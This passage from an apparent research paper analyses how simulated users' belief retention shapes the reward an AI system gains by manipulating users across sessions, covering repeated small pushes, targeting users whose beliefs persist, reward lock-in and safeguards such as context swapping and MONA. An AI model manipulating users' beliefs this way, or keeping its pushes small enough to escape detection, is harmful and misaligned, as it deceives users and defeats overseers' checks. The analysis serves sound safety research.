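where $\pi_u$ is the language model, I is information about the user, S is the user's style of writing and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. If nobody retrains the model during the simulation, any lasting change has to be in the text it receives.

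A simulated user's belief change can persist as text in three places. It can remain in the context window, which is the text the model reads at one time, including the transcript. The program running the simulation can also save the change in an external memory and copy it into later prompts, or rewrite the persona prompt, which describes the character the model is to play.

A transcript does not change over time. If the simulated user wrote "I'm at 55 now" on Monday, the model receives exactly the same words in its context window on Friday or a year later, with no sign of the delay unless someone adds a date. The simulator in *AMemGym* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, receives the current date and a dated user profile. A model told that six months have passed may play someone who has partly forgotten the conversation, but no one has set the rate of forgetting or checked it against people.

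When the program opens a new context, none of the earlier transcript carries over. If the persona prompt still describes an opponent of the policy, the simulated user returns to 45. In that case, the belief change lasts in full until the conversation ends and then disappears. The change can also disappear partway through a long conversation if the program includes only recent turns in the prompt.

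An external memory can carry the change across that break but may also alter it. In *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), the simulated user receives a summary of facts from earlier sessions of the same project, but gets no memory in sessions about one-off needs. A summary that recorded only that the user now supports the policy could turn a move from 45 to 55 into firm support, and one that left out the opinion would lose the change. The prompt in *MemAudit* (2026) includes both a base profile and a memory bank. In such a design, an old trait could conflict with a new opinion, and how much of the change lasts would then depend on how the model reconciles them.

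Rewriting the persona prompt makes the change permanent, since every later session starts from the new opinion. A designer could instead make a stored change weaken over time, as memory modules with forgetting are designed to do.

### Simulators that span many sessions

Some recent simulators follow one user over many sessions. *Momento* (2026) gives its users goals, preferences and hidden states that evolve from session to session, and generates their messages from their history and the time that has passed. It scores the assistant on whether it completed the task, satisfied the request and used the right tools, but not on whether the user's beliefs changed.

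*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates periods of up to three months, with an average of 1,991 sessions per user over the longest period. Between 13 and 18 percent of the changes to the stored information update existing information. The simulator sets the timing of these updates, so they represent changes in the user's life rather than effects of what the assistant said.

*KnowSim* (2026) keeps a record of what the simulated user knows, updates it with information the assistant provides, and uses it to generate the user's later behaviour. It was built to test how well explanations suit a user's knowledge, but the same mechanism could store a belief that an assistant had induced. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) recommends that simulators with memory should model how users change in response to the system's actions.

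A simulator can also learn its update rule from records of real behaviour. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's response to an item from the user's history. Changing five-star ratings in that history to one star changed the predicted response. The researchers then ran the simulated user for ten turns to compare the total reward of several recommendation systems. In such a model, an influence can last as long as traces of it remain in the history. Whether it fades at a human rate depends on what the records contain. The paper describes the model as a useful stand-in for reward that cannot predict individual behaviour with certainty.

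### How stable a language model's new position is

Experiments on persuading language models give some indication of how long a changed position lasts within one context. The models mostly answered as themselves, so the results may not apply to a model playing a character.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) comes closest to measuring retention. The researchers tried to change a model's stance on a controversial claim, then checked whether any new stance persisted through eight unrelated interactions. In the GPT and Mistral models, persuasion produced lasting changes more often than a control condition with no persuasion tactic, and appeals to authority and evidence worked best. The Llama model's changes hardly ever faded, but it changed its stance most often in the control condition, so persuasion produced no lasting change relative to the control.

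*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by repeating the same pressure for ten turns after it made a correct medical decision. Plain disagreement changed its answer in 22.7 percent of cases, but usually only briefly. Suggesting a specific wrong answer changed it less often but for much longer, and led to the lowest final accuracy of any condition, 84.1 percent. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth turns. Because the pressure never stopped, these results measure resistance to continued pressure and don't show whether the changes would fade after it ended.

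In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, later attempts at persuasion added less than the first. After three turns of misleading arguments about exam questions, GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27.32 percent of cases. The same model was fairly stable in the other experiment, which used a different subject and type of pressure, so a stability figure from one testbed is unlikely to hold in another.

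Nobody has established that a rating from a role-played user expresses a belief. A model that writes "55" may be predicting what the character would say, agreeing with the last argument in the transcript, or staying consistent with a number it wrote earlier, and the chatbot in training is rewarded in each case. Even when a model isn't playing a character, its stated beliefs and its behaviour can respond differently to the same conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7 percent of cases, depending on the persuasion technique, while changes in behaviour among the commercial models hardly depended on the technique.

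Language models are also only moderately good at predicting how much a conversation will change a real person's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compared their predictions with the measured belief change in 1,035 conversations between people and AI. The correlation was about 0.3 to 0.5, or 9 to 25 percent of the variation, and the predicted sizes were systematically wrong. These were immediate changes. To predict what remains a month later, a model would also have to predict how much of the change fades.

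## What a lasting belief change is worth to a system that maximises reward

A designer who has chosen how a simulated user's belief fades can calculate how much reward a system would gain by changing that belief. With two sessions, the gain depends only on the share of the change that remains at the second. With many sessions, it depends on the share that remains at each later session and on how heavily that session counts in training.

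### The value of one push

Call an attempt to shift the user's belief a push. Suppose a push raises the user's agreement by $d$ points and costs the system $c$ units of reward in the present session, perhaps because the user dislikes the pressure. After k more sessions, a share R(k) of the shift remains. If each remaining point adds $a$ units to a session's reward, that session pays $a\,d\,R(k)$ more than it would have without the push. Training gives it a weight of $\gamma^k$, so the total later gain is

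$$\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, a\, d\, R(k) = a\,d\,S, \qquad \text{where } S = \sum_{k=1}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(k).$$

The push pays if $c$ is less than $a\,d\,S$, which is the break-even cost. The long-run manipulation incentive is the difference, $a\,d\,S - c$.

S is measured in sessions, so if S is 4, the fading shift earns as much reward as a shift that stayed at full size for four undiscounted sessions and then vanished. S depends only on the user's memory and the training settings, not on how persuasive the system is ($d$) or how much the new belief improves the user's ratings ($a$). Researchers can therefore compare retention assumptions without knowing $a$ or $d$.

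The formula assumes that twice the shift brings twice the extra reward, and that the user rates each session with the beliefs they held when it began. The second assumption matters in the conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 work on influenceable reward functions. If the system asked the user, Bob, for his rating only after the first exposure had changed his mind, he would give it +100 instead of −100, and the exposure would increase the system's reward even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues consider the standard way of training language models on human feedback similar to this case, because people judge a response after reading it. In the formula, $c$ would then be negative, and the push would increase reward even if the user forgot everything before the next session.

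### A year of weekly sessions

Suppose the user returns every week for a year, so H is 52, and γ is 0.99. If the shift is permanent, R(k) is always 1, and S is the sum of the 51 later weights:

$$S = \frac{0.99\,(1 - 0.99^{51})}{1 - 0.99} \approx 39.7.$$

With the weekly retention of 0.805 from the illustrative fit, each term is about 0.797 (0.99 × 0.805) times the one before, and the sum S is about 3.9. With the fitted floor of 0.14, S is about 8.1. If the user resets after every session, S is 0.

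To express these as losses in reward, suppose the user rates each session from 1 to 10 and each point of agreement adds 0.02 to the rating. This figure is invented but modest, since a 10-point shift would raise a later rating by only 0.2.

| What the user keeps | S | Largest loss in the present rating that a 10-point push can repay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reset) | 0 | 0 |
| 80.5% of the remaining shift each week | 3.9 | 0.8 |
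| A floor of 14%, with the rest fading | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Everything | 39.7 | 7.9 |

If the belief change is permanent, inducing it increases the system's total reward even when doing so lowers the present rating from 9 to 2. If only 80.5% of the change remains from one week to the next, the later gain doesn't make up for losing even one rating point.

The floor is only 14 percent of the original effect, but it supplies about 69 percent of S in the third row. The two parts of the curve add up separately:

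$$S = \underbrace{0.14 \times 39.7}_{\text{floor, about } 5.6} + \underbrace{0.86 \times 2.93}_{\text{fading part, about } 2.5}.$$

The fading part is larger than the floor for the first six weeks, then almost disappears. The floor still adds a small amount in each of the remaining 45 weeks, so an error in the floor matters more than an equal error in first-week retention. If the true floor were 0.05 higher, S would rise by nearly 2, whereas a change of 0.05 in R at one week alone would change S by only 0.05.

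The power law from the same fit has no floor, but its long tail gives an S of about 9.1, more than twice the exponential curve's 3.9. The exact shape of the tail matters less here than whether the simulated user's belief change has a long tail at all.

### Shorter horizons and heavier discounting

The differences in the table are large because training counts a whole year of sessions almost equally. They shrink with a shorter horizon or a smaller γ.

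| H | γ | S at weekly retention 0.805 | S with a floor of 0.14 | S if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 52 | 0.99 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 39.7 |
| 104 | 0.99 | 3.9 | 11.5 | 63.8 |
| 52 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| 52 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.0 |

Retention has no effect on the incentive when H is 1 or γ is 0. Up to about ten sessions, the two fading curves give nearly the same S. A designer of a short testbed can therefore ignore the floor, but needs a good estimate of retention over the first few weeks, the period for which there is the least human evidence on AI conversations.

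At γ = 0.5, the tenth later session is weighted at about a thousandth, so even a permanent shift is worth only one full session. Under exponential fading, lengthening the horizon from one year to two adds nothing, because none of the shift remains in the second year to earn reward. With the floor, the longer horizon adds 3.4, but the last human follow-up was at ten months, so the floor in the second year is an extrapolation.

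S also depends on how often the user returns. If the belief and the discount shrink at the same weekly rates as before but the user returns every day, S over the year rises from 3.9 to about 30. The belief lasts just as long, but it adds reward in seven sessions a week instead of one. A push on a daily user would be worth nearly eight times as much if each rating rises by the same amount.

### Repeated pushes

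A system that meets the user every week can also push every week. The simplest model adds each push to what remains of the earlier ones:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\, x_t + u.$$

Here, $x_t$ is the shift just after the push in session t, and $u$ is the size of each push. The shift stops growing when the amount that fades between sessions equals the next push. At that point $x = \rho x + u$, so

$$x = \frac{u}{1-\rho}.$$

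To hold the shift at some level L, the system has to replace what fades by adding (1 − ρ)L each session. At ρ = 0.805, holding a 10-point shift takes 1.95 points of renewed persuasion a week, or nearly 100 points over a year, whereas a permanent shift would need none.

Fading therefore lowers the value of one push but also gives the system an incentive to repeat it. To see both effects, suppose the user's ratings stop improving once the shift reaches 10 points, and each point of persuasion subtracts 0.05 rating points. The other figures stay the same.

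| Retention and strategy | Later gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, one push | 7.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.805 a week, one push | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.805 a week, renewed weekly | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

If the system can shift a belief only once, fading reduces the net gain from 7.4 to 0.3. If it can renew the shift every week, the gain falls only to 2.1, so a researcher who calculated the value of a single shift would underestimate the incentive about sevenfold.

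In this model, if a push loses reward overall, repeating it loses more. Each point of persuasion loses the same reward immediately and gains the same reward later, whenever the system adds it, except near the end of the episode. There, even a push that would have gained reward overall if made earlier no longer does, because too few sessions remain to make up the immediate loss. With these numbers, the system gets the most reward if it stops pushing in the last five sessions.

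The effect of a push on the system's reward can also change once the user has changed. Bob returns to his old outlook if the system leaves him alone for one step, but influencing him still earns the system more reward over a long horizon. Once he has changed, he rewards the content that maintains his new belief, so further exposures raise the system's reward instead of lowering it. Fading is therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of influence.

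#### Do pushes add up?

The additive model makes implausible predictions. Weekly pushes of 10 points at ρ = 0.805 would eventually shift a belief by 10/0.195, or about 51 points, with 45 of them in place after ten weeks. A person who began at 45 on the 100-point scale would end at about 96, and one who began at 60 would pass the end of the scale. With the floor, every push would leave 1.4 points that never fade, and 52 pushes would add up to about 108 points, which is more than the whole scale.

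Something must limit the total shift. Each later conversation might only restore the shift to 10 points, or each push might close a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the top of the scale. In the second case, if a user starts at 45 and the first push covers 10 of the 55 points to the top, the shift from weekly pushes would level off at about 29 points. All three models give the same shift after the first conversation, but the long-run shift is 10 points if later conversations only restore it, about 29 if each push closes a fixed fraction of the distance, and 51 if the pushes simply add up.

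A simulated user whose belief change fades at a human rate after one conversation could still accumulate influence over repeated conversations in a way that no person does. The existing experiments on repeated messages are too imprecise to show how influence accumulates, so accumulation needs its own test.

### Training that ignores later reward

A designer might try to remove the incentive by setting γ to 0, which makes S zero whatever the user remembers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this does not always work. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, for example when a recommender changes what its users like.

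In their terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learning algorithm if, with enough capacity and training, the algorithm would learn the behaviour more often than chance. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. The difference between present and revealed incentives separates two remedies that both make S zero. Resetting the user removes the long-run incentive from the environment, whereas setting γ to 0 leaves it in place and relies on the training method to keep it from being revealed.

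#### A test with a one-step memory

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. In the notation used here, $c$ is 0.5, $a\,d$ is 1 and the effect lasts one step, so S equals γ. Cooperating increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0, the system should always defect, even though always defecting gives a reward of −0.5 per step and always cooperating gives 0.

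Simple learners with γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They did not change the reward function or γ, but the learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

One explanation is that the selection step works over a longer period than each learner's own updates. A learner that has been cooperating collects the resulting bonus when the learners are compared, and its copies spread. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer training loop that maximised total reward. Learners again cooperated, but only when the loop added up reward over more than one step.

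Population-based training produced some cooperation even when selection happened after every step, so the longer time between selections cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm also picks up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with a high reward, even though it lowers the current reward.

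The researchers found evidence for this in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With γ = 0 and no selection step, 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating. To get this result, the researchers had to arrange the starting conditions, which included a made-up memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without those conditions, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that the failure can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

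#### Swapping users between learners

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward at one step no longer collects the later benefit, because another learner has taken its place. For a chatbot, this would mean assigning each user to a different copy of the system at every session. The user's belief could still stay changed, but the copy that changed it would not receive the extra reward.

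In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of simple learners in most cases. But cooperation was still as high as 20 percent with ten learners and selection after every step.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. Showing a group of users a topic always raised their interest in it, and the program then rescaled the group's interests. These interests had no baseline to return to, so an earlier change faded only when the recommender showed the group other topics. Population-based training made interests change faster and further, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies drift apart and then need different recommendations.

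Population-based training also raised accuracy, so some of the extra movement could reflect better predictions. To check this, Krueger and colleagues compared systems at the same accuracy. Population-based training changed users more when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when accuracy was low. The researchers built the users' changes into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude picture of reality. The result is evidence that selection can reveal an incentive to change users, but it does not measure how strong that incentive would be in a real service.

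#### Long-term measures inside short-sighted training

The reward itself may also include the user's later behaviour. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues gave the example of a recommender that chooses each video to maximise the user's predicted watch time over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The system does not explicitly plan its next choice, but the predicted watch time depends on which videos it will recommend later.

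Suppose the company repeatedly collects data from the current recommender, updates the predictions, and deploys a recommender that chooses the video with the highest new prediction. The updated predictions estimate the long-term value of each choice under the current policy, and choosing the video with the highest value improves the policy. This is a standard reinforcement learning procedure. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as training that explicitly maximises the long-term total. They caution that accurate predictions are hard to obtain and that real users and services keep changing.

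H in the formula should therefore be the longest period that influences the reward or the choice of system. If a company trains a chatbot on ratings of single conversations but keeps whichever version earns the best ratings over a month, a belief change that lasts a month can affect that choice.

### How a longer horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the user develop differently than they would have without the system. Their theorem about long horizons applies under fairly strict conditions. There must be finitely many states, actions must have deterministic outcomes, and the user must have only two possible reward functions, one before influence and one after. The system must also be able to reach a state in which a particular action changes the user permanently.

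Each step's reward comes from the user's reward function at that step. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward from the changed user than any policy can earn without making the change. Then, by the theorem, every policy that maximises undiscounted total reward over a long enough horizon will change the user.

The formula for S gives the same result in the special case of a permanent shift. Without discounting, S is H − 1, so it grows without limit and eventually repays any finite cost. Departing from the theorem's assumptions can put a ceiling on S:

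- With a permanent shift and γ = 0.99, S can never exceed 99, however long the horizon.
- With a weekly retention of 0.805 and no discounting, S can never exceed 0.805/0.195, or about 4.1.
- With a floor of 0.14 and no discounting, S grows by at least 0.14 every session and has no ceiling.
- With the fitted power law and no discounting, S also has no ceiling, even though the shift itself approaches zero.

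A long horizon can therefore create an incentive even when the belief eventually fades. The incentive depends on whether the retained shares add up to a finite total. They do under exponential fading but not under the fitted power law, although the two curves are hard to tell apart with only a few follow-ups.

The horizon also determines which forms of influence a system can learn. If it takes ten sessions to win a user's trust and change their mind, a system trained on five-session episodes cannot discover that strategy. The formula for S leaves this out because it assumes that a single push produces the whole shift at once.

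#### When influence reduces later reward

Clickbait reverses the signs in the formula, so it increases total reward only if the immediate gain exceeds the total later loss from the user's distrust. Longer-lasting distrust therefore discourages clickbait. If full distrust lowered the rating of each later session by 0.2 points, the total loss over the year would be 7.9 points if distrust were permanent and 0.8 points if it faded by 19.5 percent a week. With a simulated user who resets between sessions, clickbait would appear to cause no later loss.

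According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could also make other strategies worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive use, which takes longer to establish and to produce reward.

Lengthening the horizon can create an incentive to influence the user and then remove it. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 per step. A policy that keeps influencing the user earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In the formula for S, by contrast, a longer horizon can only raise the value of a push, because the remaining shift always adds to the reward. A test at one horizon is therefore a poor guide to others if the user may come to resent the influence.

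The result can also depend on whether H is the length of an episode or how far ahead the system plans. In the clickbait example, a system trained on episodes of fixed length recommends proper news until the final step, then switches to clickbait because no later session remains in which that could lower its reward. A system that always plans two or more steps ahead, without ever reaching an end, keeps recommending news. The effect is reversed for a push that raises reward later. The system with fixed episodes stops pushing near the end, while the other continues because it never gets near an end.

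#### Penalties on lasting change

A designer can also lower $a$, the later reward for each point of shift, by penalising the shift that remains. If the penalty is $b$ units per point in every later session, the later gain becomes $(a-b)\,d\,S$. Because $S$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty, short-sighted training weakens both.

The 2022 recommender study by Carroll and colleagues fits this pattern. When the reward included terms that protect users' preferences, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21, as measured by users' initial preferences. A recommender that maximised only the immediate value of the same reward scored 3.61.

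## How a wrong retention assumption distorts the measured incentive

If simulated users forget at the wrong rate, the calculated value of a push will be wrong. But researchers who run a testbed usually measure what the trained system does, and a mistake about retention changes that result only if four things are true:

1. A user's later ratings depend on beliefs that the system changed earlier.
2. Training gives the system credit for those later ratings.
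3. Simulated users keep a belief change for longer or shorter than people do, over the time that separates one rating from the next.
4. The difference is large enough to change what the system learns.

### Evidence for the four premises

In simulations, later ratings depend on earlier influence because researchers build that dependence into the user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a recommender that shows a simulated user a series of political posts, which can polarise the user. The design draws on studies in which heavy exposure to the opposing side's content often increased polarisation. The researchers wanted to test what a recommender would learn if users behaved this way, and did not try to model polarisation in detail. Williams and colleagues built an advice environment in which users who take a harmful action rate later replies higher,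 which they call "an unrealistic setup".

The evidence for real people is indirect. Williams and colleagues cite research suggesting that people give better feedback to responses that support their own views. A chatbot that persuades a user of a view it often expresses should therefore get better ratings afterwards. This inference is reasonable, but neither study measured whether real people's ratings rose after a chatbot changed their minds.

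There is better evidence that training can credit a system for later ratings, at least for recommenders. The recommender in the tampering study used Q-learning and learned to exploit users' capacity for polarisation. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 recommender study, the long-horizon system moved the same simulated users' preferences further than the short-sighted one did. Nobody has shown this effect convincingly for chatbots, since Williams and colleagues' training over ten steps was too unstable to tell.

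One month after talking with GPT-4o, people kept about 40 percent of their belief change, whereas a simulated user keeps none of it after a reset and all of it if the change is permanent. Researchers can have practical reasons for using a reset. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), people completed three rounds of an experiment in sequence, but the simulation treated each round as independent to keep prompts short enough for small models and to prevent an error in one round from affecting the next. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommender systems, instead moves a user's profile towards each item the user chooses. Its built-in rule does not pull the profile back towards its original state, though researchers can substitute their own rule.

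The size of the mismatch depends on the time between ratings. Assuming full retention may be nearly right when two messages are a minute apart. The mismatch is unknown for a user who returns the next day, because the large studies of AI persuasion did not survey people that soon.

The claim that the difference in retention changes what a system learns has the least support. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that varied how long simulated users kept their changed beliefs and measured how much manipulation a system learned, though a few results come close.

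Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict their simulated users' behaviour, then used it in place of those users. They scored recommenders on engagement plus two measures of how well the content suited preferences the recommender had not influenced. With the true users, the ordinary long-horizon recommender scored 6.33 and the one trained to protect preferences scored 16.05. With the learned model, the scores were 8.91 and 14.87, which shrank the gap by almost 40 percent but kept the ranking. The ordinary recommender also did worse when trained on the learned model, scoring only 3.36 with the true users. An imperfect user model can therefore change both the measurement and the learned behaviour, although this model's errors were not specifically about retention.

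Krueger and colleagues varied the settings of their news simulation. Their main results held as long as the user base began roughly evenly mixed and its composition changed faster than individual users' interests. The results therefore depended on how quickly users changed, but the researchers did not test how quickly a change faded.

The 2024 example by Carroll and colleagues isolates the effect of fading more cleanly. The reward from influence shrinks with every step, and influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a companion version, the reward stays at 10 per step after the initial loss, and influence is the best policy for every horizon of five steps or more. A designer who wrongly assumed a constant reward would predict manipulation over a 52-step horizon, where the best policy is to leave the user alone. These results describe optimal policies, which a trained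 system may not find.

The evidence for the four premises is as follows:

| Premise | Evidence from simulation | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Later ratings depend on earlier belief changes | Researchers assume it | Indirect |
| Training credits later ratings | Experiments with recommenders, none conclusive with chatbots | None |
| Simulated and human retention differ | Follows from the simulators' rules | Follow-ups at one and ten months |
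| The difference changes the learned policy | Calculation only | None |

### Resets and permanent beliefs

If a simulated user resets after every conversation, influencing the user's beliefs in a way that would increase reward only in later conversations always loses reward, so training gives the system no incentive to learn to do it. If real users stay changed, tests with these simulated users will underestimate manipulation.

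Resetting the simulated user after each conversation can still be adequate when manipulation is rewarded within the conversation. The chatbot that lied about a booking earned a good rating before the user could discover the lie, so the false belief didn't need to last. In such cases a reset may even exaggerate the incentive to manipulate. A real customer who arrives at the airport without a ticket would probably rate the chatbot badly next time, but a simulated user who has forgotten the conversation won't lower its rating because of the lie.

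If beliefs are permanent, the error for a single push is in the opposite direction. The table shows the net gain from a 10-point push over a year of weekly sessions, using the earlier assumption that each point of agreement adds 0.02 to a later rating. The middle column uses the illustrative human curve with a floor of 14 percent.

| Effect of the push on the present rating | User resets | Human-like floor | Permanent change |
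|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +8.9 |
| Falls by 1 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Falls by 3 | −3.0 | −1.4 | +4.9 |
| Falls by 9 | −9.0 | −7.4 | −1.1 |

Suppose the push annoys the user enough to lower the present rating by 3 points. If beliefs are permanent, the system still gains 4.9 points overall, so it has an incentive to learn the push. With human-like retention it loses 1.4 points, so a testbed that assumes permanent beliefs would show an incentive that doesn't exist with real people. Now suppose the push lowers the present rating by only 1 point. A person would hold the belief long enough for the push to increase total reward, but if the simulated user's beliefs reset, the push reduces total reward and the testbed fails to detect the incentive.

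All three assumptions agree on the sign of the incentive for a push that the user enjoys, and for one that loses 9 points. A wrong assumption changes the sign only when the loss lies between two break-even values. If we assume a reset, we miss a real incentive for pushes that lose up to 1.6 points. If we assume permanence, we find a false incentive for pushes that lose between 1.6 and 7.9 points. These limits depend on invented values, so they illustrate the errors but don't estimate how often they occur.

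Even when the sign is right, the size of the gain affects how easily training can find it. Suppose each rating also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With human-like retention, a researcher comparing total discounted rewards would need more than 5,000 year-long episodes with the push that lowers the present rating by 1 point, and as many without it, for an 80 percent chance of detecting its benefit. With permanent beliefs, about 40 of each would be enough. Algorithms that estimate the value of each reply separately may need fewer episodes, but they face the same difference in the size of the gain. A system could therefore learn manipulation quickly in a testbed with permanent beliefs and hardly at all from people, even though manipulation raises total reward in both cases.

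The retention assumption also changes how often a system manipulates a user. In the earlier example of a shift held at 10 points, the system has no reason to persuade a user more than once if beliefs are permanent. If the belief fades by 19.5 percent a week, the best strategy is to persuade the user in 47 of the 52 sessions. A researcher who read one random transcript per user would find persuasion in about 2 percent of the permanent cases and 90 percent of the fading ones.

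But the pushes after the first session are much smaller, each adding about 2 points instead of 10. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a survey experiment would need about 2,600 people in each group to detect one of these pushes reliably, compared with about 100 for the first. Researchers who expected a single large push might find nothing alarming in any later conversation, even though the system was maintaining the belief all year.

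### Differences between people and beliefs

A simulator can have the correct average retention and still miss a strong incentive. If the 14 percent floor comes from a minority who keep the whole change, a system has an incentive to find them, even though the average curve would be the same if everyone kept 14 percent.

Suppose a push lowers the present rating by 2 points. If every user's belief change fades along the average curve, the later gain is 1.6 points, so no push is worthwhile. If instead 14 percent of users change permanently, a push on one of them brings a later gain of 7.9 points, while a push on anyone else brings about 0.6. A system that can recognise the 14 percent and pushes only them makes a net gain of about 0.8 points per user across the whole population. A testbed in which every user's belief change fades at the same rate would show no incentive to push.

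Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to recognise the users who reward harmful replies, even when they are only 2 percent of all users. Those users differed from the rest in how they rated a reply immediately, but nobody has shown that a chatbot can recognise whose beliefs will last. A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions might not need to predict this from a description of the user. It could push everyone slightly, then concentrate on those who still held the new opinion a month later.

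The same applies to the choice of belief, because retention varies greatly between issues. Suppose a chatbot can move one opinion by 12 points, a change that fades by 19.5 percent a week, or another by 5 points, half of which never fades. Over the year, the first change adds about 0.9 rating points and the second about 2.2. If the simulator made both fade at the same rate, the larger immediate change would always look better. A uniform rate also gives a system no reason to prefer persuasion methods whose effects last longer, which may include factual arguments.

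### Safeguards tested on the wrong users

Shortening the training horizon is one possible safeguard, and its measured benefit depends on what the simulated users remember. The table shows how much the later value of a single push falls when training counts ten weekly sessions instead of 52, with γ still at 0.99.

| What the user keeps | Fall in the later value of a push |
|---|---|
| Everything | 78% |
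| A floor of 14%, with the rest fading | 56% |
| 80.5% of the remaining shift each week | 13% |
| Nothing | No effect, because the value was already zero |

Researchers who simulate users with permanent beliefs would greatly overestimate how well the safeguard works for someone whose beliefs fade exponentially. If the simulated beliefs reset instead, the researchers would see no benefit and might discard the safeguard.

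*MONA* (2025) proposes a more elaborate version of short-sighted training. The system maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. It therefore has no reason to carry out a long plan that the overseer cannot understand. According to the paper, this replaces multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in an unintended way over several actions, with a single-step kind that is easier to address.

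A testbed that resets between conversations could not measure this benefit for manipulation across sessions, because the ordinary system would have no such manipulation to remove. The overseer's beliefs about retention could also affect training. If the overseer approves a persuasive reply because it should make the user easier to satisfy for a year, but the effect fades within a month, the overseer has rewarded persuasion that later ratings would not have justified.

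Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping was effective in the prisoner's dilemma but not in their news simulation, so testing a safeguard in only one setting can be misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, an action affected only the next reward, whereas interests in the news simulation could stay changed for much longer. The two environments also differed in other ways, so retention may not explain the different results. Even so, the test with one-step effects did not predict how the safeguard would perform with simulated users whose interests stayed changed for longer.

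Another possible safeguard is to judge every reply by the preferences the user held at the start. Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that this can cause "reward lock-in", in which the system acts to keep those preferences in place. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when training starts, the best policy under this objective keeps exposing him to them. If he stopped believing them, the system would influence him to believe them again.

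The retention assumption determines whether researchers would detect the system's influence, because they measure influence against what would happen if the system did nothing. Bob stops believing conspiracy theories when left alone, so a system that keeps recommending them to him is preventing his recovery and counts as influencing him. In a testbed where beliefs never fade, Bob would stay a conspiracy theorist either way, so the same recommendations would count as no influence.

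### Objections

One defence of existing testbeds is that they show manipulation can arise and were never meant to estimate how much would occur. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback is "not representative of real user feedback for all settings we consider", but argue that it is plausible for at least certain minorities of users, and that a small minority is enough for harmful behaviour to emerge.

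This defence holds for what they found, since their chatbots were rewarded within one conversation. It could even justify a testbed where changed beliefs are permanent, if some real people keep a changed belief for that long. But it does not cover a negative result. If a chatbot learns no long-term manipulation from simulated users who reset, that is no evidence that it would learn none from people who remember. The defence also does not help a developer choose between two safeguards, because that requires knowing how much each one reduces the incentive.

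A second objection is that companies mostly train on short conversations, so the system gets no reward for making beliefs last for months. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current reinforcement learning techniques only maximise short-term outcomes. Where that holds, premise 2 fails within a single round of training and the retention error does little harm.

Repeated retraining could bring the effect back. Williams and colleagues note that companies had already documented cycles of deployment and retraining on user feedback. Suppose January's chatbot changes some users' opinions, and those users then rate February's version more highly. Training reinforces what February's version said to them, which may include the same persuasive arguments. This could happen without a long horizon if the chatbot tends to keep saying similar things to the same people. Krueger and colleagues found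 that such a correlation between present and past actions could sustain cooperation in a short-sighted learner, though only in a simple game with specially arranged starting conditions. Whether it happens with chatbots is an open question. If it does, retention matters over the time between model versions, which may be much longer than the time between conversations.

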